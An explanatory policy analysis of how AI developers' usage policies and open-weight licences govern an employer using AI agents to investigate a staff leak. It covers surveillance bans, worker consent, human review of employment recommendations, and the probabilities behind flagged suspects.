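Many open-weight licences don't restrict what a model is used for. On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model designed to run locally, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists document analysis among its intended uses. Willison (2026), a software developer, called the licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old" in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock,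 who heads the open-technology group OpenUK, describing the licence as free of "any commercial restrictions".

Apache 2.0 gives workers no protection, though developers may well prefer such a licence. It mainly imposes duties on people who distribute copies, such as keeping the copyright notices. An employer would not breach it by letting Muse Glimmer choose a suspect and dismiss her with no human involvement. Meta also can't add an employment rule to copies that people already have, because the licence is irrevocable. Employment and privacy law still apply, and no licence can waive them on the worker's behalf.

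If the employer uses the same open-weight model through a cloud provider's AI service, the provider's rules apply. If it instead rents an ordinary server and installs the model there, it probably avoids a policy like Amazon's, which covers only the AI services and models that AWS provides. AWS's general acceptable use policy would still apply.

Some models that run on an employer's machines are not open-weight. Mistral also licenses commercial products that customers run on their own machines, under terms dated 25 March (Mistral AI, 2026). The terms contain no employment rule, but they allow Mistral to audit the customer's compliance once a year.

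An employer may also combine local and hosted models. If it searches messages with Muse Glimmer entirely on its own servers, then gives Claude the results and asks whom to discipline, Anthropic's requirements still apply to Claude's recommendation.

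## Checking whether the search itself is prohibited

An employer should find out whether the policy allows its search before planning any human review, because neither review nor disclosure can make a banned use acceptable. Review also comes too late to prevent the search, since the agent has already read the messages by the time a reviewer receives a list of suspects to correct or discard.

A security team that relies on Anthropic's exclusion for internal analysis could easily skip this check, but the exclusion lifts only the duties of review and disclosure. The bans on surveillance and privacy violations are in Anthropic's Universal Usage Standards, which apply to all users and uses, including a search whose results never leave the security team.

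### Anthropic's bans

The most important ban for a leak investigation is on targeting or tracking a person without their consent. It covers monitoring someone's physical location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations. It includes both live monitoring and "analysis of previously collected data", so it still applies when the emails are already on the employer's server. An agent that maps who has been in touch with a journalist is monitoring associations even if it doesn't open any messages.

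The ban was narrower in Anthropic's June 2024 policy, which listed only location, emotional state and communication. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* later quoted the same three. Under that wording, an employer that searched archived email could argue that it was examining old records rather than tracking anyone. Anthropic says the 2026 version draws on patterns of misuse it observed over the previous year, including in surveillance.

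Another ban covers identifying people from "anonymous or pseudonymous activity", or compiling dossiers on them, in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. The policy's example is doxxing, which means exposing someone's identity or private details. A source whom a newspaper quotes without naming is also anonymous, so the ban could cover identifying a leaker, which is the central task of a leak investigation. Whether it does depends largely on the employer's purpose. The employer would say that it wants to protect its confidential information. The worker would reply that the employer wants her name in order to dismiss her, and that dismissal is harm. But if every unwelcome consequence counted as harm, nobody could use Claude to trace an anonymous fraudster, and Anthropic probably doesn't intend that. The ban is more likely to apply to an employer that wants to frighten or punish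 a critic than to one pursuing a genuine breach of confidence.

Anthropic also prohibits scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent", which is ambiguous. It could prohibit only scoring done with neither, just as "without food or water" normally means having neither. An employer that notifies its staff could then score them even if they object. Or it could require both, just as "driving without a licence or insurance" is an offence if either is missing. The lenient reading seems more natural, because nobody can consent to a score they don't know about, so a rule that always required consent would hardly need to mention notification. The June 2024 policy banned these scores with no exception, so Anthropic has relaxed this rule while widening the one on tracking.

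The policy also prohibits using Claude to build or improve the surveillance capabilities of tools designed for these prohibited uses. Suppose a firm wants to keep staff messages away from hosted models, so an engineer has Claude write a program that scans every chat, and the firm runs it with a local model. Claude never receives a message, but the firm has still broken the rule if the scanning itself would be a prohibited use.

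Anthropic's separate privacy rules forbid violating privacy rights under applicable law and accessing private information, such as health data, without permission. They also restrict profiles compiled from several sources, but only if the profiles are for sale, licensing or disclosure to third parties and also further another prohibited use. That restriction therefore doesn't cover profiles of employees' conduct that stay inside the firm, although the bans on tracking and scoring may still apply.

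Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (16 March 2026) gives further examples for AI agents. It prohibits profiles based on protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances", so an agent shouldn't look for staff with debts or a recent divorce on the theory that they have a motive to leak. It also prohibits using someone's stored credentials to enter their account without authorization, which an agent could easily do if a worker has saved a personal email password on a work laptop.

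The same guidance bars agents from monitoring people's online activities "without notification or consent". Telling staff may not be enough, because the guidance is older than the November policy, whose tracking ban mentions only consent.

### OpenAI's bans

OpenAI prohibits attempts to compromise people's privacy, including by monitoring or profiling their private or sensitive information "without their authorization". "Their" most naturally refers to the people whose information it is, so owning the accounts probably doesn't let an employer authorize the search on their behalf. The employer could argue more convincingly that reading business messages doesn't compromise anyone's privacy when staff know it monitors the system. That argument is strong for a project channel, but much weaker for a message in which someone tells a colleague that she is pregnant.

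The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington* described OpenAI's earlier guidelines as banning only "unauthorized surveillance", which in its view left room for authorized police work. Under that wording, someone other than the person under surveillance could plausibly authorize it. The word "their", already in OpenAI's October 2025 policy, makes this harder to argue. OpenAI's business terms also work against the employer. A June 2026 copy forbids using the services in a way that violates a third party's rights. The worker is a third party to that contract, so the employer can't sign away privacy rights that the law gives her.

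OpenAI then lists uses that it never allows. One is evaluating or classifying individuals based on their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", including by profiling them, with no exception for people who have consented. Read literally, this would cover much ordinary management, such as an appraisal that calls someone reliable. But OpenAI allows its models in employment decisions after human review, so it can hardly mean to ban every evaluation of a worker. It makes more sense to distinguish an investigator's question about an act, such as whether a worker forwarded the memo, from one about a trait, such as whether she is disloyal.

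The ban on inferring emotions at work isn't limited to cameras or voice analysis, which may surprise an investigator. Asking ChatGPT which of the memo's 40 readers sound resentful in their messages would probably violate it, since the only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. Anthropic bans building or supporting techniques for inferring emotions, in workplaces or anywhere else, with the same two exceptions. An investigator can avoid the problem by asking only about what people wrote and did. If a worker wrote that she was furious and was sending the memo to a reporter, her statement about sending it is evidence regardless of her mood.

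### Whether workers have agreed

Anthropic's surveillance section doesn't prohibit "analysis or tracking that individuals have agreed to". Most large employers have a clause in the employment contract or an IT policy that lets them monitor company systems. Many leak searches are allowed if that clause counts as agreement, but most searches of staff messages are prohibited if it doesn't.

Anthropic doesn't define agreement, but one of its examples, fraud detection and anti-money-laundering screening on a financial account, strongly favours employers. Bank customers normally accept that screening in the bank's standard terms and can't keep an account if they refuse it. If that counts as agreement, so does signing an employment contract with a monitoring clause. A stricter test would also stop nearly every leak search, since a leaker would never freely consent to one.

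The argument against this is that a worker can rarely strike out the clause and could lose the job if she refuses to sign. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that workers are unlikely to consent freely because they depend on their employer, and that employers shouldn't rely on consent for most of the data they process about staff. The Board makes an exception where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew is recording in part of an office, and anyone who doesn't want to appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere. It is hard to imagine a leak investigation that works like this. European law also lets people withdraw their consent at any time, as a suspect presumably would.

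Anthropic's other example, a consumer app where the user has "opted in", fits this stricter view better. But the guidelines interpret European law, and nothing in Anthropic's policy adopts their interpretation.

European employers often avoid the legal problem by relying on a ground that doesn't require consent, such as a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information. A search could then be lawful and still breach the employer's contract with Anthropic, because the tracking ban requires consent. An employer that has told its regulator it isn't relying on consent will also struggle to tell Anthropic that its staff consented.

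Under the policy's wording, an employer has the better argument if the worker signed a clause that clearly describes the kind of search the employer carried out. Permission to monitor company email for security, for example, doesn't extend to Signal chats on a personal phone. The employer's case is much weaker if it only posted an IT policy on the intranet, because that notifies staff but doesn't show that anyone agreed. A worker also can't consent for outsiders. A journalist has signed nothing with the employer, so an AI agent that follows her posts and contacts to find her source is tracking someone who hasn't consented.

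The same question arises under OpenAI's policy, because a worker could give her authorization through a contract, and OpenAI doesn't explain what counts as authorization either. Even a freely signed clause can't permit the uses that OpenAI never allows.

Anthropic's policy gives fraud detection as an example of analysis that people have agreed to. Press summaries of the policy's exceptions could mislead employers on this point. Business Today (2026) lists "fraud monitoring" separately from consent-based tracking, which might suggest that an employer can investigate suspected misconduct without anyone's agreement.

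Anthropic also allows "aggregated or anonymized analysis" and "authorized security research", provided nobody uses them for a prohibited purpose. So the firm could ask Claude how many people in each department opened the memo. Replacing names with staff numbers would hardly make the analysis anonymized if the firm planned to look up the numbers afterwards. Searching for a particular culprit isn't research in any ordinary sense.

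Officials in Washington have complained that Anthropic's surveillance rules are vague enough to be applied selectively, according to The Decoder. Employers face similar uncertainty, and can either ask the developer for a written answer or do the disputed step without the model. A usage policy governs only what a customer does with the model, so it doesn't cover an ordinary keyword search, although privacy law still applies.

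### Four requests compared

The hypothetical firm, with its 3,000 staff and 40 readers of the memo, could ask its agent for very different things.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Search the access logs for one file | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Read all staff messages | Prohibited unless staff have agreed | Prohibited for private or sensitive information unless staff have authorized it |
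| Identify an anonymous reviewer on an outside site | Prohibited if the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the reviewer | Probably prohibited |
| Rate every employee's likelihood of leaking | Prohibited without notification or consent; needs consent if it draws on messages | Prohibited |

**Access logs.** The request for access logs starts from a file, and the firm has not yet singled anyone out. Almost any monitoring clause covers a log of who opened which file, and it is hardly private or sensitive in OpenAI's sense. A strict critic could still object that the log records people's online activities and that the firm wants it only to find someone. The answer could change if the agent picked one of the 40 names and examined everything that person had opened for six months.

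Even if the firm searches all staff messages, it is looking for a particular person, so it needs agreement from all 3,000 staff, including anyone whose contract is older than the monitoring clause. The firm might argue that it targets nobody because it reads everybody's messages, but that interpretation would prohibit searching one mailbox without agreement and allow searching 3,000, which would be a strange result.

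A broad search also casts suspicion on far more innocent people. If the hypothetical 10% error rate from the earlier example applied to all staff, the search would flag about 300 innocent people, compared with about four if it covered only the 40 readers. The firm would do better to search only those readers' work accounts for the weeks around the article's publication. It would still need their agreement, but it could show much more easily that the clause covers the search.

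The leak-tracing tool that The Decoder described has access to staff messages but may not read them all. A tool that retrieves only passages matching a published article shows investigators much less of what staff have written. It still analyses stored communications, though, so it needs agreement under a policy like Anthropic's.

Suppose someone anonymously criticizes the firm on a website where workers rate their employers. The firm gives the agent the review and staff emails, and asks whose writing style is closest to the review's. Even if the monitoring clause covers the emails, it is unlikely to cover what people post elsewhere from their own accounts. If the firm wants the name to discipline or silence the reviewer, it will struggle to deny that it intends harm.

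The firm has a stronger case if the review reveals a trade secret, but it could ask the website to remove the post without learning who wrote it. It also shouldn't have the agent pose as a sympathetic colleague to get the reviewer to talk. Anthropic prohibits fake personas that convince people they are talking to a human, and OpenAI prohibits deceit and impersonation. Some reviewers will also have legal protection as whistleblowers or organizers.

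A leak-risk rating, which estimates how likely someone is to leak, is almost by definition a trustworthiness score. Anthropic's scoring rule may allow it if the firm has notified its staff, but notification is enough only if the agent uses information the tracking ban doesn't cover, such as who has completed security training. If the agent uses messages or contacts, the firm needs consent.

OpenAI's policy has no such route, because the rating classifies people by their traits and behaviour before anyone has done anything wrong. If the leak would be a crime, the firm may also break OpenAI's ban on predicting whether people will commit offences "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling".

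Ranking the 40 readers by the evidence against them differs from scoring their trustworthiness, because the ranking concerns a single event. It becomes a trustworthiness score if the agent moves people up the list because they complained about management or seem disloyal. Even a ranking based on sound evidence may count as an evaluation under Anthropic's employment rule.

### Referring the leak to the police

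An employer that plans to report the leak as a crime also has to check the prohibitions on criminal justice uses. Anthropic bans using Claude to "make or suggest decisions" in policing and criminal justice, such as whether to investigate, arrest or charge someone. The ban applies to every user, including private companies. It goes further than the June 2024 policy, which barred "determinations on criminal justice applications" and gave parole and sentencing as examples.

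An employer's own inquiry isn't a law enforcement process, even if the employer intends to call the police later. But if the employer asks Claude whether the police should investigate a named worker, and Claude recommends that they do, the employer has used it to suggest a decision to investigate. Anthropic states that such suggestions are prohibited and do not count as High-risk AI Recommendations, so having a qualified person review them doesn't make them permissible. It is safer for a person to decide whether to report the leak and whom to name. Claude could then help organize the facts without proposing what the police should do about them.

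The tracking ban gives "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" as an example, so an employer shouldn't use Claude to keep watching a suspect's messages at a detective's request. A worker who consented to security monitoring by her employer probably didn't consent to monitoring for the police. Even if she did, the exception for consent covers analysis and tracking, not recommendations about whom to prosecute.

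OpenAI prohibits using its services for law enforcement purposes without its review and approval. The October 2025 wording mentioned only national security and intelligence. OpenAI has since added law enforcement, and describes the change as incorporating existing principles. The rule refers to purposes rather than police forces, so a private employer could need approval too.

Many inquiries have more than one purpose. OpenAI's inquiry into the hidden recording device led to both a dismissal and a referral to the FBI. If an employer would investigate anyway to protect its information and decide on discipline, a later report to the police doesn't obviously give the search a law enforcement purpose. A search to gather evidence at the request of the police probably does have one. An employer that intends from the outset to build a criminal case should ask OpenAI for approval before searching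 and describe the search precisely, because an approval covers only the partner, use and conditions OpenAI has agreed to.

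## Deciding when an investigation becomes an employment decision

Once an employer has established that it may run the search, it needs to know which of the model's outputs the employment rule covers. Anthropic's rule most plausibly applies once Claude's judgment about an identifiable worker reaches someone who might act on it. In the hypothetical leak investigation, this happens when the firm passes on a ranking of suspects, possibly before anyone has mentioned a sanction. OpenAI's rule usually applies later, when software takes an action that materially affects the worker without human review.

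These answers are interpretations, because neither company appears to have published guidance on when an investigation becomes an employment decision, or a ruling on a real case. Anthropic's guidance on agents dates from March 2026 and predates the current employment entry. OpenAI's tips for ChatGPT users recommend keeping a human in the loop for important work, which is too general to help here. An employer therefore has to work from the wording of the policies, and it would be wise to write down its interpretation before it knows whom the investigation will point to.

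### What depends on the answer

Under Anthropic's policy, an employer can wait to review a High-risk AI Recommendation until just before someone passes it on as advice or acts on it. The employer has to tell the worker only if it bases a decision on the recommendation. A firm that searches messages, finds nothing and closes the file doesn't have to disclose anything to its staff under any interpretation of the policy.

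The point at which the rule starts to apply matters most when Claude contributes early and people do the rest. Suppose Claude's search turns up three odd messages, an investigator interviews the worker who sent them, and a manager dismisses her after hearing her account. If the rule covers the search, a qualified person should have reviewed the results before the firm used them, and the firm must tell her about the AI. The firm has neither duty if the rule covers only proposed sanctions, because Claude didn't propose any.

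### Three readings of Anthropic's rule

On the broad reading, an investigation becomes an employment decision when the search begins. The best support for this is the phrase "evaluating a worker's performance or behavior" in Anthropic's employment entry, which doesn't require any sanction to follow. An agent that reads messages to see who has acted suspiciously is arguably evaluating behaviour from the first message. Anthropic also says it wants the affected person to know that AI "was involved in the advice or decision", and a search that produced the main evidence was surely involved. Marks & Clerk's summary goes further, extending the rule to uses that "may influence" someone's livelihood, but that is the law firm's paraphrase.

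The main problem with the broad reading is that the requirements apply only when someone uses the model "to provide a recommendation". A list of messages that mention a journalist is not a recommendation. Anthropic also excludes internal research and summaries, and most internal searches seem to be one or the other. Its ban on criminal justice uses expressly includes "decisions to investigate", alongside decisions to charge and arrest. The employment entry lists many decisions, down to changing someone's shifts, but not the decision to investigate a worker.

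On the narrow reading, an investigation becomes an employment decision when the model recommends a sanction. This reading relies on Anthropic's exclusion for internal work, such as research and drafts, that isn't the "ultimate" recommendation. It treats everything before a recommendation like "dismiss her" or "give her a warning" as preparation. It is the easiest reading to apply, since a proposed sanction is usually easy to recognise.

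But that exclusion doesn't require the ultimate recommendation to be about a sanction. If Claude's last contribution is a report that a particular worker was the source of the leak, that report may be the ultimate recommendation. The narrow reading would also be easy to exploit, because an employer could tell Claude to name the culprit without mentioning discipline, then have a manager choose the penalty.

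Other entries in Anthropic's list cover judgments that come before a final decision. The credit entry includes a creditworthiness assessment "used for such decisions", and the education entry lists a finding of academic misconduct separately from suspending or expelling the student. It would be odd if such a finding needed a qualified reviewer for a student but not for an employee, who could lose her income. The employment entry mentions neither assessments nor findings of misconduct, which gives the narrow reading some support, but "evaluating" a worker's behaviour seems broad enough to include finding that she broke the rules.

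Under the middle reading, an investigation becomes an employment decision when an output singles out a person and the employer relies on it. Two of Anthropic's exclusions support the first condition. They cover business operations that "do not advise or decide about a specific individual" and fixed rules under which the model "exercises no judgment about the individual". The second condition comes from the review requirement, which protects people who "might rely" on advice and people affected by a decision. Anthropic's June 2024 policy similarly required review of advice, recommendations and "subjective decisions" that directly affected individuals, and only encouraged it for other content.

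The middle reading also has a weakness, because reliance isn't part of the definition of a High-risk AI Recommendation. An employer may not know whether it has relied on a ranking until someone has made the decision, and "might rely" is a lower standard than actual reliance. It would be safer to apply the rule as soon as the model's judgment goes to someone with the power to act on it, such as the worker's manager, whether or not that person uses it. With this change, the middle reading fits the text better than the broad or narrow one.

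An investigator doesn't break the rule just by looking at the agent's ranking, because somebody has to read an output to review it. If she has suitable training or experience and the authority to change the recommendation, she can be the reviewer herself.

### Six outputs from the example

The table applies the adjusted middle reading to the hypothetical firm, where 40 people read the leaked memo. "Wording" marks results that follow fairly directly from a policy's text, and "interpretation" marks the rest. Neither developer has confirmed any of these results for a leak investigation.

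| Output | Anthropic's employment rule | Where another reading of Anthropic's rule differs | OpenAI's employment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of matching files | Does not apply (wording) | Broad: arguably applies | Does not apply (wording) |
| List of 40 people with access | Does not apply if the names come straight from the logs (wording) | Broad: arguably applies | Does not apply (wording) |
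| Ranked list of suspects | Applies once it goes to someone who might act on it (interpretation) | Broad: applies from the search. Narrow: does not apply | Does not apply, unless the ranking in effect decides what happens (interpretation) |
| Memo naming one person | Applies once it goes to someone who might act on it (interpretation) | Broad: applies from the search. Narrow: applies only if the memo proposes a sanction | Does not apply if a person decides what to do next (wording) |
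| Draft dismissal letter | Does not apply if a person has already decided; applies if Claude is proposing the dismissal (wording) | No difference | Applies if an agent sends the letter without human review (wording) |
| Agent suspending an account | Applies if the agent chose the worker (interpretation); does not apply if it carries out a person's decision or a fixed rule (wording) | Narrow: applies only if the lock amounts to a sanction | Applies if the lock materially affects the worker and nobody has reviewed it (wording); what counts as material is interpretation |

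The requirements don't apply to the list of 40 people, because Claude only copied their names from a log. They would apply if the firm asked which of the 40 had no good reason to open the memo, because Claude would then have to assess each person's job and conduct. The length of the list doesn't matter. If the log shows only one reader, the output makes her the obvious suspect, but the requirements still don't apply because Claude has exercised no judgment about her. A manager who dismissed her on that basis could easily be wrong, since someone else might have seen a printout, but that would be the manager's mistake.

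Investigators might use Claude's ranked list only to decide whose work messages to read next, and then find an email in which one worker sent the memo to a reporter. Her dismissal would rest mainly on the email, so the firm could reasonably describe the ranking as internal analysis. That argument might not succeed, because the ranking led investigators to the email. It would be much weaker if the head of security instead forwarded the ranking to the worker's manager.

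A memo that names one person as the likely source is easier to classify, and cautious phrasing makes little difference. "The evidence is most consistent with her being the source" is as much an evaluation as "she did it". A memo that sets out the facts about all 40 readers and draws no conclusion is closer to a summary, but it can still single out one person, for example by giving her two pages and everyone else a line.

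Whether Claude is making a recommendation when it drafts a dismissal letter depends on what the manager asked for. If he has already decided to dismiss the worker, Claude is carrying out his decision. If he asks for whatever letter the evidence supports, Claude has to choose between a warning and a dismissal, and its choice is a recommendation. Claude's draft might also accuse her of breaking the IT rules when he asked only for a letter about the leak. If he leaves that accusation in, he is relying on Claude's new evaluation of her behaviour.

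Other paperwork could fall into another of Anthropic's high-risk areas, legal work, which covers preparing legal documents for an individual "to sign or file". This arguably includes a settlement agreement that Claude prepares for the dismissed worker to sign, in which case someone with legal expertise would need to review it.

### Personal ChatGPT accounts

The table assumes the firm uses a business account. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual accounts, flatly ban using output about a person for purposes such as employment decisions. The ban applies much earlier than either employment rule because it depends on the user's purpose. If an investigator wants the list of 40 names in order to discipline one of them, using the list could already break the terms.

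A work email address doesn't determine which terms apply. OpenAI may move an account registered with an employer's email address into the employer's business account after giving notice. Until it does, the investigator presumably remains under the individual terms. People who live in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK have separate terms, so an investigator there would need to check those instead.

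### An agent that suspends an account

The condition about materially affecting a person comes at the end of a list of actions, decisions and other steps in OpenAI's rule, but it most naturally applies to every item. Suspending an account is an action, but on this reading an agent may do it without review if the effect on the worker is trivial.

A work account isn't an essential service in the usual sense, so most arguments will be about the worker's "other consequential interests". Whether a lock is material depends partly on how long it lasts, whether she loses pay, whether her colleagues can tell that she is under suspicion, and whether she loses access to documents she needs to defend herself. Even an afternoon's lock could be material if she has a disciplinary meeting that day and her evidence is in her inbox. A lock on one project folder is less likely to be material than one that stops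 her working altogether.

OpenAI doesn't specify when the human review has to happen, so an employer could argue that it can come after the agent acts. It is safer to assume that the review must come first, as Anthropic expressly requires. If an agent locks an account at 2 a.m. and a person checks the lock at 8 a.m., the worker has been without access for six hours under a suspension that no human had reviewed.

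When an agent locks a worker out without giving anyone a recommendation, it makes more sense to treat its conclusion that the worker should lose access as the recommendation under Anthropic's policy, and the lock as its implementation, than to read the policy very literally. On a literal reading, the requirements might not apply to the agent, but it would be strange if Claude needed a reviewer when it suggested a suspension and not when it imposed one on its own initiative. The policy's employment entry also lists acts such as hiring and terminating, and the policy makes users responsible for what their agents do through connected systems.

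Locking a worker's account can fall under the employment entry even if she stays at her desk on full pay. The lock may not be a disciplinary action, but the entry also covers evaluation, and the agent has evaluated her if it locked the account because it classified her behaviour as suspicious.

The two policies can differ when an agent follows a fixed rule. Suppose the firm has told its agent to lock any account that downloads more than 500 files in an hour. Anthropic's policy excludes fixed rules that leave the model no judgment, so Claude can lock the account without a reviewer. OpenAI's policy has no such exclusion, so the same lock breaches it if the lock materially affects the worker and nobody reviews it. If the firm's security software applies the rule without either company's model, neither policy covers the lock.

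An agent that controls doors could also trigger Anthropic's separate requirements for physical equipment, which cover locks and barriers "that could confine a person". Cancelling an employee's building pass normally keeps them out, but it could trap them inside if staff also need a pass to leave.

### Managers who rely on the ranking alone

If a manager receives the ranked list and dismisses the person at the top without reading any of the messages, Anthropic's exclusion for internal analysis is very hard to invoke. Neither Claude nor the manager did any analysis after the ranking, so the ranking was in practice the ultimate recommendation. The manager may also be the qualified reviewer, since the policy doesn't require two people, but accepting a ranking is not the same as meaningfully reviewing it.

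The result under OpenAI's policy is less clear. A person made the decision, so the employer can argue that it automated nothing. A critic could reply that the policy covers automated "decisions" as well as actions, and that a manager who always dismisses whoever ranks first is only announcing the software's decision. The EU's highest court has ruled that a score can be a decision under data protection law if someone else draws strongly on it, but OpenAI's policy contains no such rule. The critic's argument would be hard to prove from one dismissal, but much stronger if the employer had run twenty investigations and dismissed the top-ranked suspect every time.

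### Decisions that a person has already made

Anthropic's exclusion for carrying out a person's decision presumably applies only if that decision identifies the worker. "Find the leaker and dismiss them" doesn't qualify, because the manager has chosen the penalty but left the agent to choose who receives it. A standing instruction to suspend anyone who leaks to the press also leaves that choice to the agent. It isn't a fixed rule either, since the agent has to judge whether someone has leaked. But an instruction to suspend a named worker's account until Monday leaves the agent nothing to decide about her.

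The exclusion also doesn't cover the advice that led to the decision. Suppose Claude writes a memo naming a worker, the manager decides to suspend her based on it, and Claude then closes her account. Closing the account needs no further review, but the memo needed review before the manager relied on it, and the firm still has to tell the worker that AI was used. Otherwise any employer could avoid the requirements by having a manager state the decision before Claude carried it out.

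A manager can also reopen a final decision. If a dismissed worker appeals and the manager asks Claude whether to uphold the dismissal, he is asking for a new recommendation about her. If he only asks Claude to summarize her grounds of appeal for his own use, the exclusion for internal summaries probably applies.

### Investigations split among several tools

An employer might have Claude rank the suspects, then give the ranking to another company's model, which proposes a dismissal. If "ultimate" means the last AI recommendation in the whole investigation, Claude's ranking is only internal analysis, and any employer could avoid Anthropic's requirements by using a different model for the final step. A better test is whether the decision depends on Claude's judgment about the worker, even if another tool passed that judgment on. Anthropic hasn't endorsed this test, and its exclusions don't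 mention other companies' models.

A similar problem arises under OpenAI's policy if ChatGPT ranks the suspects and a separate program automatically locks the top-ranked suspect's account. The policy prohibits "any use" of OpenAI's services for automating high-stakes actions without human review. That is probably broad enough to cover this arrangement, because the firm used ChatGPT to automate the lock even though ChatGPT didn't lock the account itself.

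Splitting an investigation can also make weak evidence look strong. In the earlier example, a message search flagged 80% of leakers and 10% of innocent readers, so a flagged worker had a 17% chance of being the source. If a second tool has the same rates and errs independently, there is a 64% chance that both tools flag the source, and on average they both flag 0.39 of the 39 innocent readers. A worker with two flags then has about a 62% chance of being the source (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.39)).

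If the second tool only read and repeated the first tool's results, the chance is still 17%. A manager who hears that "both systems identified her" can't tell whether this happened. The firm should record what each tool received, what it produced and who saw the output. This record would also help show which developer's rules applied at each step.

### Informal sanctions

Employers often act on a suspicion without starting a formal process. A manager might take the suspected leaker off a project, stop inviting her to meetings or pass her over for promotion. Anthropic's employment entry lists promotion and changes to hours or pay, but not projects or meetings. The omission probably makes little difference if Claude has judged her the likely source, because the entry covers the evaluation itself, and taking her off the project is a decision based on that evaluation.

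The firm therefore has to tell her that AI contributed to a decision it may have hoped she wouldn't notice. A manager can't avoid that conversation by calling the change a routine reallocation of work if Claude's memo was the real reason for it.

OpenAI's rule will rarely apply to informal sanctions, because managers usually impose these themselves. It could apply if an AI agent that assigns work stopped giving the employee projects after reading a report about the leak. Losing the work that determines her bonus would probably be material, unlike losing one minor task.

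### Contractors and former staff

If "worker" includes contractors, as seems likely, a firm that ends a contractor's engagement on Claude's recommendation has the same duties as one that dismisses an employee. An agency worker is a harder case because the firm may only ask the agency to replace her, and the agency then decides whether to keep her. If the firm sends the agency Claude's memo, the agency might rely on its advice, so a qualified person should review the memo first. Ending a contract with a large consultancy is different because the decision is about a business. But it would be safer to treat a freelancer who trades through her own one-person company as an individual.

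A former employee is no longer a worker in the ordinary sense, and the firm can't suspend or dismiss her. It could still withhold a deferred bonus, give her a bad reference or mark her as someone not to rehire. Anthropic's entry doesn't mention former staff, but if the leak happened while she worked there, assessing what she did then is arguably still evaluating a worker's behaviour. If the firm later has Claude reject her job application because of the "do not rehire" mark, the part of the entry on job candidates clearly applies.

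OpenAI's wording avoids this difficulty because it protects any "person" affected in an area such as employment. A firm therefore still needs human review before letting an agent cancel a former employee's deferred bonus.

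## Carrying out the human review

Human review helps a worker only if the reviewer could reach a different conclusion from the model. Anthropic's policy comes close to requiring that, but OpenAI's specifies only "human review". Neither sets out a procedure, so an employer has to design its own. In a leak investigation, that procedure has to reliably detect when the tool has identified the wrong person.

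### The parts of Anthropic's standard

Anthropic requires a qualified person with the training or experience to evaluate the output "in that field". The field here is presumably staff management, but the findings in a leak case depend on technical records. A human resources manager who can run a disciplinary hearing may not know that backup software can open a file under a worker's name, and a security analyst who understands the log may not know what sanction the firm normally imposes. The two can review the case together, but one person must be competent to judge the recommendation, with help if necessary, and have the power to change it. A manager who can't follow the evidence even with an analyst's help isn't qualified.

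The policy doesn't define "meaningfully review", but on any ordinary reading a review wouldn't qualify if its outcome was fixed in advance, or if the reviewer saw a name and a confidence score but none of the messages behind them. The policy sets no minimum time. A reviewer might need ten minutes for a case that depends on one email and several days for one that depends on a pattern across 300 emails.

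Authority to change the result means the reviewer can clear the worker, choose a lighter sanction or conclude that the firm doesn't know who leaked the memo. Someone who can only approve or delay the recommendation doesn't have that authority. A reviewer may also have it formally but not in practice. For example, a middle manager is unlikely to contradict a chief executive who has already told the board that the firm has found its leaker.

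The reviewer also remains responsible for the "accuracy and appropriateness" of the firm's decision. In a leak case, the decision is accurate if the worker was the source and appropriate if the sanction fits what she did. Because the responsibility covers the decision as well as the model's output, a reviewer who approves a written warning should know if a colleague later changes it to a dismissal. The policy doesn't cover what happens if someone else confesses a month later. But it would be odd if a person who "remains" responsible could ignore the confession, so the firm should let the reviewer reopen the case.

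### OpenAI's undefined review

OpenAI's usage policy contains none of these parts. The closest guidance is in its terms for individual accounts, which tell users to check output for accuracy and appropriateness, "including using human review as appropriate", and not to treat it as their only source of facts. This suggests that OpenAI sees review as checking the content. But "as appropriate" leaves the amount of checking to the user, and the same terms ban using output about a person for employment decisions, so they can hardly guide a dismissal. A business customer would be safer applying Anthropic's standard to both companies' models.

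### How much a flag proves

Before looking at the evidence against one worker, the reviewer should work out how often the tool would flag someone innocent. Suppose there is one leaker, whom the tool has a 90% chance of flagging, and it has a 1% chance of flagging each other person. These assumed rates describe a much better tool than the one in the earlier example. An employer will rarely know its tool's actual rates, because measuring them would take many past leaks with known culprits.

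| People searched | Expected flags on the leaker | Expected flags on innocent people | Chance that a flagged person is the leaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 staff, including the leaker | 0.9 | 2,999 × 0.01 ≈ 30 | 0.9 / (0.9 + 29.99) ≈ 3% |
| The 40 who opened the memo, if the leaker is certainly one of them | 0.9 | 39 × 0.01 = 0.39 | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.39) ≈ 70% |
| The same 40, if there is only an even chance that the leaker is one of them | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | (0.5 × 39 × 0.01) + (0.5 × 40 × 0.01) = 0.395 | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.395) ≈ 53% |

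The tool is equally accurate in all three rows. The results differ because the rows differ in how many innocent people the tool could wrongly flag and in how likely the leaker is to be among the people searched. In the company-wide search, a flagged worker is about 97% likely to be innocent, even though the tool wrongly flags only 1% of innocent staff. A manager who hears the 1% figure could easily conclude that the worker is 99% likely to be guilty.

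The reviewer also needs to know how many people the tool flagged. Suppose it flagged exactly one of the 40 readers, and it makes its errors independently. There are three ways this could have happened, and their relative likelihoods are:

- it flagged the leaker and nobody else: 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891
- it missed the leaker and flagged one innocent reader: 0.1 × 39 × 0.01 = 0.039
- the leaker wasn't among the 40, and it flagged one innocent reader: 40 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.396

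If the leaker is certainly one of the 40, only the first two are possible, and the chance that the flagged reader is the leaker is 0.891 / 0.93, or about 96%. If there is only an even chance that the leaker is among them, the figure falls to 0.891 / 1.326, or about 67%. So a single flag can be strong evidence, but its strength depends heavily on whether the memo got out some other way, which the tool can't measure.

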